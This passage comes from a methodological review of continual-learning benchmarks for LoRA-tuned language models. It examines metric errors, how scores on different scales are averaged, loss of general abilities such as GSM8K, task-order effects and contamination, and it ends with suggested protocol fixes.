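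| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 3 | No repeats | None | Very large gaps, such as the collapse of an ability |
| Qiao and Mahdavi | 3, or 2 on SuperNI | 3 per order | None in the main results | Averages with less seed noise, but no estimate of that noise |
| Tiwari and Ji | 2 | Not given with the results | An unlabelled ± for each order | A result that repeats under both orders |
| *MedCL-Bench* | 8 | One score per order | Standard deviation and bootstrap interval | Paired tests between methods |
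| *TASSO* | 1 | 7 | Standard deviation | Repeatability on that one sequence |

Many papers copy their task orders from earlier work, which makes comparison easier but leaves too few orders for an exact paired test to reach significance. Wang, Li and colleagues describe their results as statistically significant but report no test. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, EOUPCT beat O-LoRA, a LoRA variant, by 1.8, 4.3 and 2.6 points across the three task orders. A paired t-test on these differences gives p = 0.06. Better evidence is that EOUPCT had the highest average under all three orders on all six models, although the models come from only three families.

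### Checking what the reported scores measure

The final score in these papers is A_T, with other measures replacing accuracy on some tasks. However, Tiwari and Ji's printed formula for "average performance" averages each task's score just after the model learned it, which is learning accuracy. This may be a misprint, but the difference is large for methods that forget a lot. For plain replay on Long Sequence, they report an average performance of 56.2 and a backward transfer of −12.2. If they used the printed formula, the final average was about 44.8.

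Wang, Li and colleagues publish the full 15 × 15 score matrices for two methods, EOUPCT and the competing GainLoRA, so readers can check their numbers. Their formula for forgetting, which averages the drop in score since each task was learned, gives 4.8 points for EOUPCT and 7.8 for GainLoRA, but the paper reports 6.0 and 9.0. The separate metric called the forgetting measure gives 6.0 and 9.1, so they probably used that instead. EOUPCT leads by about 3 points either way, but comparing its 6.0 with another paper's backward transfer would be a mistake.

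### Averaging scores on different scales

Accuracy doesn't work for summaries, so researchers score generated text by its overlap with a reference text. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. BLEU counts the short phrases they share. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use accuracy for classification and one-word answers, and the mean of ROUGE-L and BLEU for other tasks. Qiao and Mahdavi, and Tiwari and Ji, combine accuracy with ROUGE-L.

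A good summary can have a ROUGE-L of 25 because it uses different words from the reference, whereas an accuracy of 25% on a yes-or-no question is worse than guessing. Averaging the two treats a point on either scale as equally valuable, and the choice of scale can decide which method wins. In this invented example, two methods each learn one classification task and one summarisation task:

| | Classification accuracy | Summary ROUGE-L | Summary BLEU | Average with ROUGE-L | Average with BLEU |
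|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 80 | 24 | 8 | 52 | 44 |
| Method Y | 76 | 29 | 10 | 52.5 | 43 |

Y has the higher average when the summaries are scored with ROUGE-L, but X does when the same summaries are scored with BLEU. BLEU scores are lower here and differ less between X and Y, so the classification task has more influence on the average.

Using the same measure for every task doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues score all fifteen SuperNI tasks with ROUGE-L. At the end of their first task order, EOUPCT on Qwen3-4B scores between 8 and 31 on the six summarisation and dialogue tasks, and between 59 and 93 on the other nine. Those six are 40% of the tasks but contribute only 14% of the total score.

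The same proportional loss can therefore change the average by very different amounts, depending on the task. EOUPCT's score on one dialogue task fell by a third, from 11.6 to 7.8, which lowered its average by 0.25 points. GainLoRA's score on emotion classification also fell by about a third, from 83 to 54, which lowered its average by 1.9 points. EOUPCT's overall lead over GainLoRA is 2.3 points, and 72% of that lead comes from emotion classification and one set of science questions. EOUPCT leads on nine tasks, ties on one and trails on five.

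Small test sets add noise. One of TRACE's arithmetic tasks has 81 test questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error from sampling on that task is 5.6 points, which adds about 0.7 points of uncertainty to the eight-task average.

The simplest remedy is to report classification and text generation separately. Another is to divide each task's score by the score joint training reaches on it. Qiao and Mahdavi report final averages of 80.4 on five classification tasks and 37.2 on SuperNI. Joint training reached 80.9 and 45.2, so the ratios are 0.99 and 0.82, much closer together than the raw averages. Because these ratios divide overall averages, tasks with high scores still count for more, so it is better to divide task by task and then average. Ratios can also exceed 1, since SAPT-LoRA, which trains on generated examples of old tasks, averaged 50.9 on SuperNI, higher than joint training.

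### Abilities that no task in the sequence covers

A pretrained model can answer history questions, write programs and solve arithmetic problems before the first task begins. Average accuracy on the seen tasks doesn't measure whether fine-tuning damages these abilities.

Wang, Li and colleagues test general knowledge after every task with 2,098 questions from nine subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They measure the loss of general knowledge as the original model's accuracy minus the accuracy after the last task. The table gives this loss in percentage points, averaged over three task orders.

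| Model | Method | Science and mathematics | Humanities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Sequential LoRA | 3.5 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| | EOUPCT | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Sequential LoRA | 7.0 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| | EOUPCT | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | Sequential LoRA | 11.5 | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| | EOUPCT | 0.9 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Testing after every task also shows when accuracy falls. With CLoRA, a method that restricts the direction of LoRA updates, accuracy declined steadily as the model learned more tasks. With EOUPCT, it declined much more slowly and at some stages rose above the original model's.

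Wang, Zhang and colleagues found much larger losses on tests that require the model to write out a solution. After the last TRACE task, they tested the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems whose solutions they checked by running the code, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The table gives results for Gemma2-9B. MiLoRA is a version of LoRA that starts from the weakest components of each weight matrix.

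| Method | Order | Final score on seen tasks | Backward transfer | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential LoRA | 1 | 50.2 | −6.8 | 37.2 | 73.1 |
| | 2 | 51.6 | −4.6 | 32.3 | 56.9 |
| | 3 | 52.0 | −4.6 | 28.7 | 3.9 |
| MiLoRA | 1 | 49.9 | −4.2 | 50.6 | 73.5 |
| | 2 | 53.2 | −0.9 | 47.6 | 73.7 |
| | 3 | 54.3 | −0.9 | 44.5 | 5.5 |

For both methods, the third order gives the highest final score and the best backward transfer, but the model can no longer solve the mathematics problems. Judging only by the first two measures would mean choosing the worst of the three models. The collapse in mathematics is too large to ignore, but each row is a single run, so it may come from the order, from chance variation in training or from both.

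Replay doesn't protect the abilities a model had before training on the sequence, because the stored examples come only from the sequence's tasks. With Llama3-8B under the second task order, replay led to almost no forgetting of those tasks (a backward transfer of −0.2), but the model scored 3.3% on GSM8K. On three of the four models, every method that updated the full network scored below 7% on GSM8K under all three orders.

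Some of this loss may be a change in how the model answers rather than in what it can do. MMLU only compares the probabilities of four answer letters, but GSM8K usually needs several steps of reasoning, and a model trained on thousands of short answers may stop writing out those steps. Briefly retraining it on a few worked solutions would help tell these two possibilities apart, much as a linear probe does for image classifiers. The main results of Wang, Zhang and colleagues have no row for the original models, so they show which method kept the most performance but not how much each one lost.

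None of the three task sequences tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests. A model in public use needs to be tested on a separate, fixed set of such requests after every update, along with the tests of general knowledge.

### Does the order still matter?

Task order often matters for large pretrained models, but less consistently than for small networks trained from scratch. The table gives the final score of sequential LoRA on seen tasks under each paper's three orders. The SuperNI results come from Wang, Li and colleagues, and the TRACE results come from Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

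| Benchmark | Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNI | Qwen3-8B | 50.1 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 1.9 |
| SuperNI | Qwen3-4B | 45.1 | 40.8 | 48.6 | 7.8 |
| SuperNI | Llama3-8B | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.8 | 6.9 |
| SuperNI | Llama3-3B | 37.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 6.1 |
| SuperNI | Gemma2-9B | 41.2 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 1.3 |
| SuperNI | Gemma2-2B | 34.7 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 7.0 |
| TRACE | Llama3-8B | 46.0 | 44.4 | 32.1 | 13.9 |
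| TRACE | Mistral-7B | 45.7 | 41.6 | 45.2 | 4.0 |
| TRACE | Gemma2-9B | 50.2 | 51.6 | 52.0 | 1.8 |
| TRACE | Qwen3.5-9B | 49.9 | 43.1 | 50.4 | 7.3 |

Gemma2-9B's average score is stable across task orders on both benchmarks. On TRACE it changed by only 0.8 points, even when the researchers trained all the model's weights. But a stable average can hide serious problems. On TRACE, the model's GSM8K score collapsed under the third order. On SuperNI, its sequential LoRA score stayed near 41 under every order, while EOUPCT reached about 54.

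The larger model was less sensitive to task order in the Qwen3 and Gemma2 families but not in Llama3, so the evidence that larger models are less sensitive is weak. *MedCL-Bench* compared model sizes on only one task order, so its results can't show whether size affects this sensitivity.

None of these runs was repeated under the same order, so part of each range is training noise. Qiao and Mahdavi provide better evidence that order matters, because they average three seeds per order. Sequential LoRA on SuperNI scored 18.4 under one order and 26.8 under the other. This 8.4-point gap would be within two standard errors only if the standard deviation of single runs were about 5 points or more.

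The drop for Llama3-8B on TRACE looks like forgetting but mostly isn't. The identity that links final accuracy to backward transfer lets us recover the score just after learning:

| Order | Final score | Backward transfer | Implied score just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0 | −4.4 | 49.9 |
| 2 | 44.4 | −7.6 | 51.0 |
| 3 | 32.1 | −2.8 | 34.6 |

Under the third order, the model forgot the least but learned its tasks about 15 points less well. Reducing forgetting alone could not have recovered most of that loss.

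Task order matters less when training changes less of the model. Tiwari and Ji tested prompt-based methods and replay on LLaMA-2-7B, and no method's average performance differed by more than 3.4 points between the two orders of either benchmark. By contrast, training all the weights of Llama3-8B on TRACE gave final scores of 39.2, 29.8 and 20.1 for three task orders.

Task order can also change the ranking of methods. LoRAMoE trains several LoRA corrections and chooses among them. On SuperNI with Gemma2-9B, O-LoRA beat it by 1.2 and 8.3 points under the first two orders and lost by 4.8 under the third. All three TRACE orders end with Python code completion, so they can't show how much the final scores depend on which task comes last.

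### When "new" tasks are already familiar

A pretrained model may already be able to do most of a task before training on it. The published matrices for EOUPCT on Qwen3-4B show this, because they include each task's score before the model trained on it.

After training only on science questions, the model scored 80.1 on the next task, commonsense questions. Training on that task raised the score to 81.0. Across the fourteen tasks after the first, the model averaged 54.7 just after training on each task, but that training raised its score by only 13.3 points on average. Five tasks account for 87% of the total gain. On the other nine, the score changed by 6 points or less, and on one of them it fell. A high final score on those nine tasks is little evidence of continual learning, because the model did about as well before training on them.

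A model's score on a task it has not yet trained on sometimes changes too abruptly to reflect a change in knowledge. Before GainLoRA trained on a task about relations between words, its score on that task was 95.7 after the first task in the sequence, 20.2 after the second and 89.9 after the third. A likely explanation is that each round of training changed the form of the model's answers, and ROUGE-L penalises a correct answer in the wrong form.

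Pretraining may also have included the test questions. Developers of these models rarely publish their full training data, and many of the datasets have been online for years. If the model has memorised some answers, a high score on a task before training on it doesn't show transfer from earlier tasks, and a later fall may reflect lost memorisation instead of a lost skill. Comparing methods on the same starting model reduces this problem, since they all begin with the same memorised answers. But a method that preserves the original model's behaviour also preserves those answers, which raises its score.

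A few additions to the protocol would make the results easier to interpret:

1. Test the original model on every task before training starts, and report the gain from training next to the final score.
2. Include some test questions written after the model's pretraining data ends.
3. For a few tasks, train a control model on the same sequence without that task, as in the probe experiments on image classifiers.
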